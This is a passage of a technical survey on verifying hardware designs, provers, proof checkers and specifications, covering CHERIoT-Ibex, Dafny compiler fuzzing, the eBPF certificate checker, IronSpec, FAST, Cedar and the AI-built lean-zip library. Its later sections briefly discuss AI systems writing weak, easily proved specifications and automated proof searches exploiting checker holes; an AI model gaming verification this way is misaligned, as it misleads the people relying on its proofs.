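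Sockeye is much better at exposing errors in a manual that make hardware look unsafe than errors that make it look safe. When the solver finds a violation, the engineer gets a specific sequence to try on the board, but a proof leaves nothing to try, so an error in the manual can go unnoticed. Fiedler and colleagues call this the limit of their method and suggest fuzzing the hardware or verifying its design. They also acknowledge assuming that the translation of the manual is accurate, the tools are correct, and none of the parts they left out is security-critical. The models treat each memory request as finished before the next one starts, so they could miss an attack that depends on overlapping requests.

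### Proving the processor design

Engineers can also prove that a processor's design matches its specification, which would remove an assumption from every software proof that uses the specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for a small open-source processor that Microsoft designed for embedded devices.

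CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability combines an address with the range of memory a program may use and what the program may do there. Programs can narrow a capability but never widen it. All of the memory protection depends on this rule, so a processor that breaks it could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to another part of the system.

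Ploix and colleagues proved that the processor design sends memory the sequence of reads and writes that the specification requires, if both start in the same state. They translated the specification into a hardware language and ran it alongside the design in a model checker, comparing their results for each type of instruction. They then proved that the processor's state doesn't change between instructions, so what they showed for single instructions extends to programs of any length.

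The work revealed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features. Ploix and colleagues count four that broke the rule against widening, although they describe five that appear to do so. One was an arithmetic overflow. The processor checked a memory access by subtracting its size from the upper limit of the permitted range. If the stored limit was 0 and the access was 4 bytes, the result wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, so almost any address passed.

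Another bug arose because the designers wrongly assumed that the current address would always be valid when the processor saved it during an interrupt, so they left out a check. They assumed this because the processor raises an error when a program jumps to an address outside its permitted range. But it raises the error only once the memory responds, and an interrupt could arrive before then. The processor would then save a capability with altered limits. A random test would have had to time the jump, the slow response and the interrupt exactly right to find the bug. The attempted proof failed and produced an example of it.

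The design was at an early stage, so the 30 bugs should not be taken as the number that proof finds and testing would miss. Ploix and colleagues have no doubt that intensive simulation would have found some of them, but think it unlikely to have found many of the subtler ones. They also verified the original Ibex processor, which is ready for production and extensively tested, and found only two bugs. One was more or less harmless, and the other was not a significant vulnerability.

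The finished proof still depends on many assumptions. Ploix and colleagues had to modify the official specification, so their theorem applies to their modified version. They did not prove the arithmetic of multiplication and division, and they excluded debug mode and memory bus errors. They assume that memory responds within ten clock cycles and that the processor and the specification start in matching states. They did the last steps of the argument on paper, and no tool has checked them. They also rely on a commercial model checker and on a prototype translator for the specification, which they tested with an existing test suite. The proof is about the design, so it does not rule out manufacturing faults in a particular chip.

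One assumption is that every capability the processor loads from memory has a valid format. Ploix and colleagues partly justified it by proving that the processor never creates an invalid capability, so every capability it loads must be valid if nothing else writes to memory. They acknowledge that a faulty device with direct access to memory, or a second processor core, could break this assumption. The hardware proof therefore relies on the same assumption about devices as seL4's proof.

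The theorem also covers only what the processor reads and writes, but not when it does so. A separate verification project, VeriCHERI, found that a timing attack on CHERIoT-Ibex could in principle reveal a little information about any word in memory. Ploix and colleagues say a proof like theirs cannot find such a flaw. The software above would need a leakage model even if every instruction were proven correct.

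CHERIoT-Ibex was manageable to verify because it has only three pipeline stages, no branch predictor and no built-in cache. Reid and his colleagues checked far more complex processors at Arm, but their proofs covered only a limited number of steps and left out exceptions and memory management. A team whose software runs on a processor that complex cannot yet replace tests of the hardware model with a proof like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex.

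## Testing provers, verifying compilers and proof checkers, 2020 to 2026

The proof for CHERIoT-Ibex relies on a commercial model checker, and every machine-checked proof relies on a similar tool. If the tool rejects a correct program, the developers cannot continue until they find out why, but if it accepts an incorrect one, they see the success message they were hoping for and have no reason to look again. For example, IronFleet's build script passed incorrect programs without a warning.

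Around 2010, Bormer and Wagner pointed out in *Towards Testing a Verifying Compiler* that people take the correctness of program verifiers for granted and seldom verify or thoroughly test them. They tested VCC, a Microsoft tool that proves C programs correct. VCC adds about 2,900 lines of definitions and axioms to each program, describing things like C's memory and arithmetic, and passes the resulting formulas to the solver Z3. One false axiom could let VCC prove something false about a program. To see how many of these lines a test exercised, Bormer and Wagner removed them piece by piece and checked whether VCC's answer changed. They also wanted to compare VCC with other verifiers, but had trouble finding several that accept the same source code and give comparable answers.

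### Knowing the right answer in advance

Testers can check a compiler by running the compiled program and looking at the output, but to check a prover they have to know whether a statement is true, which is what the prover is supposed to determine. They can build a statement whose answer they already know, change a statement in a way that preserves its answer, or compare several tools' answers to the same statement.

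An early campaign tested Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, on random C programs generated by Csmith. In a personal account of his move from formal methods to fuzzing, Donaldson (2026) reports that this led Frama-C's developers to fix fifty bugs. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated programs with undefined behaviour despite its safeguards.

Many verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula true. To prove that an array index never exceeds 9, a verifier has the solver search for values that make it exceed 9. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that there are none, the verifier reports success. The dangerous error is therefore returning "unsatisfiable" when such values exist.

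Donaldson describes a method called semantic fusion that looks for such errors. The tester starts with two formulas known to have solutions:

x > 0 and x > 1

y < 0 and y < 1

The tester then introduces a new variable z, which stands for x + y. This means that x equals z − y and y equals z − x, so the tester can replace some occurrences of x and y and join the results:

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

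This formula looks quite different from the original two, but it must have a solution, because any solutions of the originals also satisfy it when z = x + y. For example, x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy all four conditions. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug.

The method also works for two formulas without solutions. The tester joins them with "or" and adds the condition z = x + y, and the result has no solution either. A solver that returns one is wrong, but the error is less dangerous for a verifier's users, because the verifier would report a failed proof and somebody would investigate.

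Donaldson and others used a similar idea on commercial equivalence checkers for hardware. These tools check whether a circuit correctly implements a design written in a form of C++, and chip makers rely on them when approving a design for production. Their fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are equivalent, by construction, to trivial circuits. If the checker reports a difference between the two, it has failed to prove a true equivalence.

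That is the harmless kind of error, but the testers can often turn it into the harmful kind. Suppose a complicated design always outputs 5. The checker reports that it is not equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 5, and gives a counterexample in which the design outputs 7. The testers then run the checker on the same design and a circuit that always outputs 7. If it reports that they are equivalent, it has proved a false statement. Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds in major commercial checkers, and the vendors confirmed and fixed them.

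### Correct proofs, incorrect programs

Dafny, the language Microsoft researchers used to write IronFleet, comes with a verifier and a compiler. The verifier checks the source code, and the compiler then translates it into C#, Go, Python, Java or JavaScript. If the compiler silently produces wrong code, neither a code review nor another run of the verifier will reveal the error. Amazon uses Dafny for an encryption library, among other things.

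Amazon had already sponsored XDsmith, a fuzzer that can generate programs to test the compiler and programs with a known verification result to test the verifier. But it could not generate loops or object-oriented code. *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (2024), by Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, describes two new fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, that cover much more of the language.

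fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz both compile each random program into all five languages and compare the outputs. This misses any mistake in the part of the compiler that all five share, so each fuzzer also checks the output another way. fuzz-d includes an interpreter, written independently of Dafny's code, that computes what the program should print. DafnyFuzz tracks every variable's value while it builds the program. It can also write several equivalent versions of a program, for example with e2 + e1 in place of e1 + e2, and check that their outputs match.

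An oracle like this has to follow Dafny's rules exactly. In Dafny, −7 divided by 2 is −4 with a remainder of 1, while in Java it is −3 with a remainder of −1, so Donaldson and colleagues had to build Dafny's version of division into DafnyFuzz. In several other places, the documentation was unclear and the fuzzers reported false bugs, so Dafny's developers clarified it.

The campaign found 24 new bugs that XDsmith could not have found. Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 of them and fixed nine when the paper appeared. Donaldson and colleagues class nine of the 24 as soundness issues, in which the compiled program runs but gives a wrong result or stops with an error. Dafny's team had tagged five of these nine as soundness issues, and the testers classed the other four themselves. The remaining bugs made the compiler crash or produce code that the target language's compiler rejected, so a developer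 using Dafny would have noticed them before release.

In one of the nine, a program creates a set containing one array and asserts that the set has one element. The Java version printed 2. In another, two calls to the same method each create new arrays, so comparing the results should give false. The Java version compared the arrays' contents instead of their identities and printed "true".

These results show that Dafny can compile a correctly proved program into an incorrect one. They don't show that its verifier accepts false proofs, because the testers switched the verifier off to run more programs. In eight-hour runs, fuzz-d exercised only about 46% of the lines in Dafny's code and DafnyFuzz about 39%, while Dafny's own regression tests exercise 74%. The fuzzers still found bugs that those tests had missed, and when the researchers planted small faults in the compiler, the fuzzers caught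 some that the regression tests did not.

A team can avoid trusting a compiler by checking each of its outputs, as the seL4 developers did with GCC. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Copilot, a language NASA engineers use to write programs that monitor experimental aircraft and rovers. The tool compares each Copilot program with the C code generated from it and tries to prove that the two behave identically. It took just under a year to build.

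Running it on Copilot's own test examples revealed memory errors, incorrect C code and operations whose meaning differed between Copilot and C. For example, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number returned 1 for an input of 0, when it should have returned 0. A monitor that relied on this function could have raised a false alarm or missed a real one. The developers have fixed these bugs. The approach still requires trust in an SMT solver and in a simulator that models the compiled C code.

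### A proof checker inside the Linux kernel

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so many systems let a large, untrusted solver search for the proof and have a small program check it. The small program is then the only part whose bugs matter for soundness. A recent attempt to use this design in Linux shows how it can go wrong.

Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the kernel to process network traffic or observe the system. The kernel first runs a verifier to check that each program uses memory safely and will finish. The verifier tracks only rough ranges of values, so it rejects some safe programs. Suppose a program writes some data to an 800-byte buffer and then uses only the remaining space for a second write. The verifier calculates that the second write starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. Because it doesn't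 track that the two numbers always add up to 800, it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a research extension, lets the user supply the missing proof. The kernel generates a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails. A solver outside the kernel shows that the formula has no solution and returns a certificate that lists its reasoning in small steps. For the buffer example, the certificate has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. A checker in the kernel, about 5,500 lines of C, then checks each step.

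Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, set out to replace this checker with a verified one and found 13 bugs in the original.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked proof steps | 1 | The checker accepts any equation that cites certain rules |
| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule treats two joined values as equal whichever comes first |
| Missing checks | 4 | Rules meant for true-or-false formulas also accept numbers |
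| Memory errors | 2 | A search can write past the end of a 64-entry array |

A failed correctness proof revealed that one rule for simplifying comparisons between products was unsound. The rule treats "64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2" as equivalent to "64 is less than 0", which is right in ordinary arithmetic because both are false. But a signed 8-bit number cannot exceed 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which makes the first comparison true while the second is still false. The rule needed a condition that the products fit into the available bits.

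A single false equation is enough to defeat the checker, because anything follows from a contradiction. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that uses this rule to derive a contradiction without mentioning the program. The original checker accepts it as proof that any program passes any safety check.

Some of the bugs were harmful only in combination. One rule let a certificate state that two lists are unequal, which an attacker could exploit only if another rule let it state that they are equal. A second bug made that possible. With both bugs, a certificate could "refute" the condition x = y, even though it has solutions.

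On the 361 program files in BCF's evaluation, the checker accepted 7.2% of all proof steps without examining them. Normal use did not reveal this error because the solver was producing correct proofs.

Cai and colleagues also replaced the genuine certificates for two of BCF's example programs with forged ones, and a running kernel loaded both programs. Both were safe, since genuine certificates for them exist, so the test shows that the kernel accepted a worthless proof, not that it loaded a dangerous program. But the 13-step certificate would work equally well for a dangerous program. Ordinary Linux users were not exposed, because the researchers had to add BCF to Linux themselves as a set of patches.

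### What 64 million certificates add to a proof

The verified replacement, Keel, is written in C and specified in the proof assistant Lean. Cai and colleagues proved that the implementation accepts a certificate only if the kernel's formula has no solution, that it makes no memory errors, and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. They developed the proofs with AI tools and checked every one in Lean.

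The trusted base includes the kernel's verifier, which writes the formula, and the definition of arithmetic on fixed-width numbers. It also includes the formal models of C and of the kernel functions that Keel calls, a program that prints the verified model as C text, and the C compiler.

The researchers took about 1,700 genuine certificates and altered them at random, replacing whole terms and steps as well as flipping bytes. In four 30-minute campaigns, they ran Keel and the original checker on about 64 million altered certificates and compared the results step by step. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, and tools for detecting memory errors and undefined behaviour reported none.

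Cai and colleagues write that "fuzzing cannot add to a proof" but that it tests the proof's assumption that the printed C code, compiled by a real compiler and run on a real machine, behaves as their model of C predicts. In the sum of doubts described earlier, the clean result can lower the terms for the printer, the compiler and the model of C. It is not evidence that the kernel's verifier generates the right formula.

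The fuzzer did find such faults in the original checker, and the evidence would mean little if it could not. The researchers report that it exposed seven of the 13 bugs, including two they had not found any other way. One of those two was in code that only prints an error message to a log, which a person reviewing the proof rules would hardly look at. The fuzzer did not expose the array overflow, which appears only when a formula is nested more than 64 levels deep, so it might also have missed a similarly rare fault in Keel's compiled code.

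The fuzzer's 64 million tests probably rarely or never exercised the routine that tidies Keel's memory when a proof grows large. Among the genuine certificates, this routine ran only on those of at least 285 kilobytes. The fuzzer started from certificates smaller than 64 kilobytes, and it steered its tests towards unexplored code in the original checker, not in Keel. In a smaller experiment that partly covers this gap, Cai and colleagues compared the compiled program with their model of C on all 1,891 genuine certificates, including the large ones, and on 16,770 runs in which they made memory requests fail. The results always agreed.

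### Testing an equivalence checker from three directions

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, tested their own trusted base more systematically. Their tool uses a language model to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Nobody has to trust the translation, because the tool then tries to prove that the old and new programs behave identically. It proved this for 109 of 115 programs.

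The proof depends on two parts of the tool. One turns each compiled program into formulas, and the other uses Z3 to check whether the two sets of formulas can give different results. If the first part encodes even one instruction incorrectly, the tool might certify a wrong translation. Dasu and colleagues therefore tested both parts against software that shares no code with theirs.

They first tested instructions one at a time. For each of 43 instructions, they ran a tiny program on 200 random inputs in both their own tool and an existing eBPF interpreter, and used the official standard to settle any disagreement. The two tools eventually agreed on all 43 instructions, and the comparison revealed a bug in the interpreter that its developers fixed in a later version.

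Next they ran ten complete network programs on 200 generated packets each and compared the tool's predictions with what the Linux kernel did. They repeated this with data already stored, because a lookup that finds something takes a different path from one that finds nothing. The tool and the kernel agreed every time. The kernel's testing facility does not support every type of eBPF program, so the other types are covered only by the tests of single instructions and of the checker.

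Finally, the researchers tested whether the equivalence checker detects differences. It found every program equal to itself in 359 checks and flagged every pair in a set of deliberately different programs. The researchers also changed one small part of a program's compiled code at a time and kept the 119 changes that altered its behaviour. The checker detected all of them when it compared the changed code with the original.

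The checker missed none of the 119 changes, so if they are a fair sample, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of such changes. But a language model's mistakes are unlikely to look like a single altered field, so the miss rate for real mistranslations could be different. The three oracles are also less separate than Dasu and colleagues suggest, because the first test uses an interpreter to supply the answers and the last uses it to determine whether a change alters behaviour.

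At least one weakness came from how the tool models programs rather than from a coding error. Some instructions update memory atomically, so two processors cannot interfere with each other. The tool follows one sequence of instructions at a time, so it could not distinguish an atomic update from an ordinary one and would have accepted a translation that dropped the protection. Comparing single runs with the interpreter would not have revealed the problem, because both versions would have given the same result. The researchers added a separate check that counts the atomic instructions in both programs.

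### Do bugs in these tools matter?

Donaldson, who has spent years finding such bugs, says there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software. But he adds in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are, and mentions a debate on the question at a recent research seminar. Bormer and Wagner cite an older argument by Beckert and Klebanov that a powerful tool that is correct enough may be more useful in practice than a weaker one that is entirely correct.

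The results for Keel partly support this view. A kernel with the faulty checker and a kernel with the verified one reached the same verdict on all 1,588 files from real eBPF projects. The faulty checker had thirteen bugs, including one that made it routinely skip steps, but they made no difference to anyone who used it honestly. Similarly, Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no CompCert bug caused by an error in the Coq proof assistant.

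Documented cases of a false proof letting a defect into a deployed program are also hard to find. The closest is a flaw in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which analyses programs automatically but doesn't produce a proof that others can check. To save time, the verifier skips paths through a program that it treats as equivalent to ones it has already examined. According to Dasu and colleagues, a mistake in this step, recorded as CVE-2023-2163, made it accept programs that could write outside their permitted memory. They also report that the verifier has more recorded vulnerabilities than any other part of the eBPF system. These records show that attacks were possible, but don't establish that any took place.

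These cases differ in whether somebody is looking for the bug. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the claims a team finally submits to a prover is false, and that the prover wrongly accepts one false claim in 10,000. Then only one submitted claim in a million is both false and accepted. But an attacker who knows about the bug can choose a claim that triggers it, so the low rate of wrong acceptance no longer offers any protection. The kernel's verifier and BCF's checker are exposed to such attacks because both receive input from people who may be hostile.

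In a third situation, between these two, a search finds a hole in the checker without anyone intending it. Donaldson recommends using language models to propose large numbers of candidate proofs, and notes that their mistakes only waste time as long as the checker rejects them. If the claim is false and the checker has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly accepting each attempt, there is an almost 10% chance that it will accept at least one of 1,000 different attempts. A search that stops at the first accepted proof will find a hole in the checker if it keeps going long enough. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a prover's record with human authors may overstate its reliability for automated ones.

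The usual defence is to keep the trusted part small. Proof assistants such as Lean pass every finished proof to a kernel, a small program that checks each step, so errors elsewhere in the system can't produce a false theorem by themselves. BCF followed the same principle and still had 13 bugs in about 5,500 lines, so even a small checker needs testing or proof.

A team can also check the same proof with a second program. Cai and colleagues mention SMTCoq, which checks solvers' certificates with a checker proven correct in Coq, and lean-smt, which converts one solver's proofs into Lean proofs. As with the two legs of a safety case, a second checker helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes. A checker that copied BCF's table of rules would have accepted the same false rule about products.

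Donaldson points out that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification. He thinks reviewing and testing specifications, including by fuzzing, is more important than ever now that AI systems write so many of the proofs.

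## Testing specifications and the match between model and code, 2023 to 2025

A proof checker misses mistakes in the specification and cannot establish whether the program in the theorem is the one running in production. Researchers look for gaps in specifications by altering the code or the specification. They look for differences between a proven model and the shipped code by running both on the same inputs.

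### A sorting specification with a gap

Suppose a team wants to verify a sorting routine and writes this specification:

for every position i, out[i] ≤ out[i+1]

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, call this a mistake that many newcomers to verification make. The output has to be in order, but nothing connects it to the input. Now replace the whole routine with one line:

return [ ]

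If a specification requires only that a sorting routine's output be in order, a version altered to return an empty list will verify, although it throws away the user's data. Testers call such an altered program a mutant. A correct sorting routine also satisfies the faulty specification, so verifying that routine again would never reveal the gap.

The team can fix the specification by also requiring that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If the team instead required the output to equal the input, no program could satisfy the specification for an unsorted list, and the team might spend days looking for a bug in correct code.

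### FAST and its use of tests as a referee

Fonseca and colleagues used a similar mutant to expose IronFleet's missing guarantee. But a mutant that still verifies may be harmless, because a good specification can allow more than one implementation. A sorting specification, for instance, should accept any correct sorting algorithm. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* (Ji and Xu, 2023) presents FAST, a tool that uses a project's existing tests to help decide which of these mutants matter.

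The specification, the code and the tests all come from the same requirements. If different people wrote them, they are unlikely to share an omission. FAST makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs both the verifier and the tests on each changed version.

| Does the mutant verify? | Does it pass the tests? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The specification omits something the tests check |
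| Yes | Yes, and they cover the change | The gap is intentional |
| Yes | Yes, but they do not cover the change | Unclear, so a person has to decide |
| No | Yes | The tests may be incomplete |
| No | No | Both work as expected |

A test that expects [1, 2, 3] from the input [3, 1, 2] fails on the empty-list mutant, so the first row applies. Even when the last row applies, there can still be a gap if the mutant failed verification only because of an obsolete proof hint.

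Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a small program for a digital currency. FAST found 404 places to change and tried one random change at each, plus some combinations. Sixteen of the resulting mutants still passed verification, and 13 of them exposed real omissions in the specification, which have since been fixed. Of the three false alarms, one mutant behaved exactly like the original and two differed in ways the specification deliberately allowed. Eight of the 13 mutants failed the tests, four of them only after the test setup was improved, and people had to identify the other five.

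The most serious omission was that the specification did not require an account's transaction counter to go up by one each time the account sent a transaction. A mutant that added zero instead still passed verification. Without the increase, somebody could resubmit an old payment and have it take effect again.

The second target was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The s2n code had 6,772 places to change, and each verification took tens of minutes. FAST could not try every combination, so it used a strategy from fuzzing. When a mutant removed some of its parent's verification errors or caused a new one, FAST kept it and changed it further. After 72 hours, 348 mutants had passed verification. Ji and Xu examined 22 of these and judged that 21 exposed omissions and one was harmless. One mutant passed both the verifier and the tests even though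 it would crash whenever it reached a particular line.

The 21 out of 22 result is not an estimate for all 348, because Ji and Xu prioritized mutants that had failed tests. The evolutionary search also contributed less than one might expect, since 327 of the survivors needed only one change, made in one attempt. Ji and Xu argue that mutants needing several changes usually expose more interesting gaps.

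These omissions could let a later mistake, or a backdoor planted by a malicious developer, pass verification, although none of them is a bug in the shipped code.

### How IronSpec tests a specification

FAST needs finished code that verifies. IronSpec's three methods apply to Dafny specifications, and two of them also work before any code or proof exists.

The simplest is a sanity checker of about 300 lines, which examines the specification without running the verifier. It gives its most serious warnings when the conditions on the output never mention the input or don't constrain the output at all. The faulty sorting specification triggers the first warning.

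The second method adapts unit testing. The tester picks an input and an output, such as [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2], and tries to prove that the specification rejects the pair. This proof fails for the faulty sorting specification, so the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair. That proof succeeds, which confirms the gap. If neither attempt succeeds, the verifier may only need more hints.

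The third method mutates the specification and leaves the code alone:

1. Change one operator, for example ≤ to <.
2. Discard the new version if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the code is already known to satisfy it.
3. Discard it if it makes the proof succeed trivially.
4. Rerun the full proof with the new version.

If the proof still succeeds, the code satisfies a stricter specification than the one its developers wrote. A person then has to decide whether they meant to leave that freedom. (For conditions on the input, IronSpec looks for weaker versions instead.)

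Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six open-source systems. The sanity checker provided the first hint for five, the unit-style proofs for three and mutation for two. The specification in an Amazon encryption library would have accepted an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message.

The unit-style proofs exposed three bugs in the attacker model in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers running a blockchain agree even if some of them are malicious. One bug wrongly stopped the attacker from forwarding signatures taken from certain messages. The other two let messages contain signatures from honest computers that those computers had never sent. The first bug hid the effects of the other two, so the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers removed the wrong restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed a violation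 of the safety property. That violation depends on the forged signatures that the model wrongly allows, so it is evidence against the model, not the protocol.

### False alarms and missed gaps

Goldweber and colleagues' mutation testing produced 61 survivors across all the specifications they tried, and they classed 13 as false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so about half of those survivors were false alarms. The overall rate of about one in five is lower because it includes 36 survivors from small specifications with deliberately planted faults. The false alarms in QBFT still had some use, because they led the researchers to ask whether its attacker was too restricted.

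IronSpec's mutation method can also miss an obvious gap. When it was given a faulty sorting specification and correct code, no mutant survived. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra conditions in the code's proof. In the example above, a simpler obstacle is that changing an operator cannot add a missing condition about the elements.

Mutating code instead takes human time. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) mutated 794 Dafny programs and examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, which led them to five weak specifications.

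A later tool replaces part of that judgement with evidence that anyone can recheck. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it and still give different outputs for the same permitted input. Their tool shows that a specification is weak by supplying a second program that verifies against it and an input for which the two programs' outputs differ. It shows that a specification is strong by proving, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output.

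One of their examples calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also verifies. The benchmark containing this specification had labelled it strong.

Silva and colleagues certified 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) in two benchmarks as weak. But their definition of weakness doesn't separate good specifications from bad ones. A route planner's specification that rightly accepts any of several equally short routes counts as weak, while a sorting specification that mistakenly requires descending order counts as strong.

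### Comparing Cedar's model with its code

Even a perfect specification is of little use if the proof is about code other than the code that runs. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might permit users to edit lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar's engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

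*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar written in 1,673 lines of Lean. The team proved several properties of the model, including that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Applications run 15,693 lines of separately written Rust instead of this model. The team decided against shipping C code generated from Lean because they expected it to be hard to debug, and they thought the tools for proving properties of Rust code directly were too limited.

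They therefore connect the two with differential testing, in which a fuzzer generates rules, data and requests for both. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that about 100 million of these tests run each night.

Useful inputs are hard to generate. If the fuzzer generates rules and data independently, most rules refer to things that do not exist in the data, and the tests mainly exercise error handling. The team's main generator therefore creates a description of the users and objects first, then generates data and rules that fit it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in its rules were just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7%.

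The team found four bugs while modelling and proving, and 21 by testing. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the model and the code. It found the other 11 by testing properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

Some disagreements came from errors in the model or from unclear definitions. In one, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another, the model and the code measured the length of text differently. The word "naïve" has five characters but usually takes six bytes to store, and either number could be its length. The team eventually dropped the length feature because it confused users.

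The tests covered far more code than the proofs did, including the parser, which has no model, so these numbers do not show that testing is five times as productive as proof. The proof work also found a bug that testing had missed, which could make the program that checks rules for type errors run forever. Random tests had almost no chance of generating the rare inputs that trigger it.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, including this one. For three, the fuzzer did not produce the necessary input. Another three involved malformed text, which the generators did not produce systematically, and the last three were in functions that no test called. A night of 100 million tests without a failure is therefore strong evidence only about the kinds of input the generators produce.

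### When the model's steps are too large

Cedar is fairly easy to compare with its model because each request has one right answer. In a distributed system, the result also depends on timing. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied ZooKeeper, which other systems use to coordinate their servers. They ran a model checker on a model of ZooKeeper and separately compared the model with the code.

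They describe three common kinds of mismatch. A model may treat several operations as one indivisible step, ignore the order in which threads on a server run, or leave out a step. For example, when a ZooKeeper server accepts a new leader, it records the leader's number, saves pending data and sends a confirmation. An earlier model did all this in one step, so it could not represent a crash partway through.

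Adding every detail of the code to a model makes the search too large. The existing model of ZooKeeper already took more than ten days to check for three servers with a few crashes and network failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore modelled only the part they were examining in detail and kept the rest simple. They found six severe bugs, and ZooKeeper's developers have merged the fixes.

### Requirements that nobody thought of

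Mutation testing compares a specification with code, so it can reveal something the code does but the specification does not require. It cannot reveal a requirement missing from both. For example, if the developers of a data store never considered that deleted records should become unreadable, the code has no erasing step for a mutant to remove. Cedar's method has the same limit if the requirement is missing from the model, the code and the tested properties.

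jmason.ie (2026) quotes a recent case, in which a fuzzing campaign against a verified compression program found that an attacker could make it unavailable. The proofs had not failed, because no specification ruled this out.

Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what its users want, because they express their intentions informally and there is no formal object to check it against. An older system can sometimes partly serve as that reference. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon spent four years building a verified replacement for the engine that authorises requests to its cloud services, aiming to match the old engine's behaviour. This approach can preserve unwritten requirements as well as unnoticed mistakes.

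### Specifications written by AI

AI systems now make proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson had never used Lean, but with AI he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof. However, if the AI system also writes the theorem statement, it may choose a weak one, such as "the number of rungs is at least zero", because weak statements are usually easier to prove.

Writing proofs by hand also makes people study the definitions closely, which is how Cedar's team found four bugs. If an AI system writes the proof, perhaps nobody will study the definitions that closely. If one model writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three may contain the same misunderstanding, so the tests lose much of their value as a check in FAST.

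Pant recommends checking what a specification means before generating the code and the proof. IronSpec's unit-style proofs suit this well, because a reviewer can choose examples from the original requirements before seeing what the AI system wrote. For the sorting routine, a reviewer would only need to check whether the specification accepts an empty output for the input [3, 1, 2].

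## Agents that write proofs and agents that test what they assume, 2026

When people had to write every proof, verifying software took too much work for most teams. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British research agency ARIA. ARIA also cites Bursuc and colleagues (2025), who gave general-purpose AI models formal specifications and asked them to write programs that could be verified against those specifications. The models succeeded for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% of those in Rust and 27% of those in Lean. By early 2026, AI had written and verified a whole compression library, and a second AI agent then tried to break it.

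### What the lean-zip theorem covers

zlib is a compression library in C that countless programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert it to Lean. The result is called lean-zip. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude needed little human guidance and had no special training in theorem proving. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress in February 2026.

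De Moura, Lean's chief architect, mentions a single agent. Another account's figure of ten agents may come from a different Lean project. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes that project as a small verified language that ten agents built in a weekend.

The main theorem applies to any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

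The 1-gigabyte size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the compression format. The proof used a limit on the number of steps, and 1 gigabyte was a bound for which the proof worked. In a later version of the theorem, shown on a slide in June (Lean, 2026), the user chooses a maximum output size instead.

The theorem rules out a serious kind of error, in which the library silently returns altered data. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it does not require that files get smaller or that the compressed data follow the zlib format. The evidence that lean-zip follows the format comes partly from zlib's tests. The theorem covers decompression only for data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. It also sets no limit on time or memory.

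### Fuzzing lean-zip without its theorems

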